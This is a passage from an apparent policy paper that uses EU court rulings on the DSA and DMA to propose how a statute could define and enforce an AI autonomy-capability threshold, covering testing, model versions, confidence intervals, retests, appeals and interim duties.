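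This ruling suggests that an AI law might survive in court without a detailed test, but such a law would not work well. Published token budgets for a single software benchmark vary more than thirtyfold, so developers who chose their own methods would produce scores that nobody could compare. Many platforms report only that they have fewer than 45 million users, and the court did not criticise this. An AI law should require developers to report the actual score, because a regulator needs to know whether a model is just below the threshold or far below it.

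### The counting method in the Meta and TikTok cases

A week after the Zalando judgment, the same court ruled on challenges by Meta and TikTok to their 2023 supervision fees. Large platforms pay these fees to fund their own supervision, and the amount depends partly on user numbers. To compare companies fairly, the Commission had counted users by the same method for all of them, using data from two outside firms, and had attached the method to each company's fee decision.

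In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. But the court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission had to put it in a delegated act, the kind of detailed rule that the EU AI Act also provides for. The Commission must consult national experts before adopting such an act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can then object. The court rejected the Commission's argument that putting too much detail in a delegated act would be "counter-productive" because the method might need updating every year.

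The court annulled both decisions but kept them in effect while the Commission corrected the problem, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. Both judgments were under appeal by the end of March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission faced 11 pending cases about these fees at that time.

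Together, the rulings mean the Commission could designate platforms without an official counting method, but could not impose a general method by attaching it to individual fee decisions. They interpret the DSA, so they don't settle what the AI Act requires. Still, an autonomy test would need updating more often than a method for counting users, so a statute should state which parts of the test a regulator may change quickly and which need a formal rule.

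### ByteDance's attempt to rebut a presumption

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large digital companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company that meets thresholds for size and user numbers is presumed to be a gatekeeper, much as the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The company can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission.

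ByteDance, TikTok's owner, met the size threshold because its worldwide market value exceeded €75 billion, although its EU revenue was below the alternative threshold of €7.5 billion a year. It argued that most of its value came from China and that many TikTok users also used rival services. The Commission designated it anyway in September 2023. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains that the General Court found that the Commission was wrong to dismiss low EU revenue as irrelevant, but still upheld the designation. ByteDance's arguments did not meet the standard required of any company, which was to cast doubt on the presumption "with a high degree of plausibility".

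ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi advised the court, in a non-binding opinion, to dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling". If they were, the Commission would have to investigate before designating the company. The company would also have to submit all its evidence with the notification.

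Some companies have rebutted the presumption. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright, and decided after investigations not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing and Edge.

The DMA's deadline for evidence would work poorly for AI. ByteDance already had users and revenue when it notified the Commission, but an AI developer may have to notify before training ends, when it has no finished model to test. A law that uses compute as a presumption should let the developer submit test results later, and the duties should apply in the meantime.

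### What the statute would have to settle

The table lists the choices lawmakers must make to write an enforceable autonomy trigger, and gives example rules for a two-stage law. Lawmakers could reasonably choose other rules.

| Choice | What the law must settle | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Tasks, success rate and pass mark | 50% success on private software tasks that take a newly hired engineer eight hours |
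| Version | Which variants count as one model | All variants built on the same base model; the strongest result counts |
| Scaffold | Tools, instructions and number of copies | The best set-up that the developer sells or uses itself |
| Budget | Tokens, time and attempts | The largest budget the developer offers, with scores at two lower ones |
| Tester | Who tests, with what access and funding | A public body, paid through a fee on all developers above the compute threshold |
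| Error rule | Which part of the confidence interval counts | Upper bound for reporting and security; lower bound for limits on release |
| Retest interval | When an old result expires | After six months, or sooner after further training or a major new tool |
| Models near the threshold | What happens if the interval includes it | A second tester repeats the test, and the regulator combines the results |
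| Interim duties | What applies before a result or during a dispute | Isolation, monitoring and protection against theft |
| Appeal | Who decides, how quickly and on what evidence | A technical panel within 30 days, then a court |
| Updating | Who may change the tasks, pass mark and compute threshold | The regulator replaces tasks; the other changes need a formal rule |

The version rule decides whether a developer can avoid a duty by dividing its products. In a July 2026 ruling on Apple, the General Court treated the App Store's versions for different devices as one service because they have the same purpose, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Purpose works poorly as a test for AI, since a company's smallest and largest chatbots may do the same job with very different abilities. Grouping variants by base model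 would be more accurate, and would put Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together because they are versions of the same model with different safeguards.

Paying for tests through a common fee would stop developers from rewarding lenient testers. The DSA already uses such a fee. In 2025, the Commission charged the designated platforms about €54.8 million for their supervision in 2026.

A small measurement error would matter less if different duties depended on different ends of the confidence interval. With a threshold of eight hours and an interval of 5 to 20 hours, as in the earlier hypothetical, the developer would have to report the result and strengthen security because the upper end is above the threshold. It could still release the model because the lower end is below it.

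The rule on repeated tests matters as much as the test itself. Suppose a model is above the threshold and each test has a 90% chance of detecting this. If one low score clears the model and the developer can demand up to three independent tests, the chance of escaping the duty rises from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9^3). Combining all the results would remove the advantage of retesting.

Interim duties are necessary because courts are slow. The General Court ruled on Zalando's designation 862 days after the Commission made it. If time horizons doubled every 131 days, they would grow about 95-fold in that time. An appeal that suspended the duties could outlast the model's commercial life, so the duties should continue unless a judge finds a strong reason to suspend them.

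A developer should also be able to get a ruling after its model has become obsolete, since the same question may arise with its next model. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) describes a comparable case. The General Court decided that the owner of the video site Stripchat still had an interest in challenging the site's designation as a very large platform, even though the Commission had ended the designation in 2025.

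Updates need a timetable as well as a responsible body. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline. It also notes that Congress can let an agency issue an urgent rule first and take public comments afterwards. This procedure would be suitable for changing the compute threshold after random tests had found several capable models below it. If the agency changed the pass mark, it could apply the new one only to models whose training had not yet begun.
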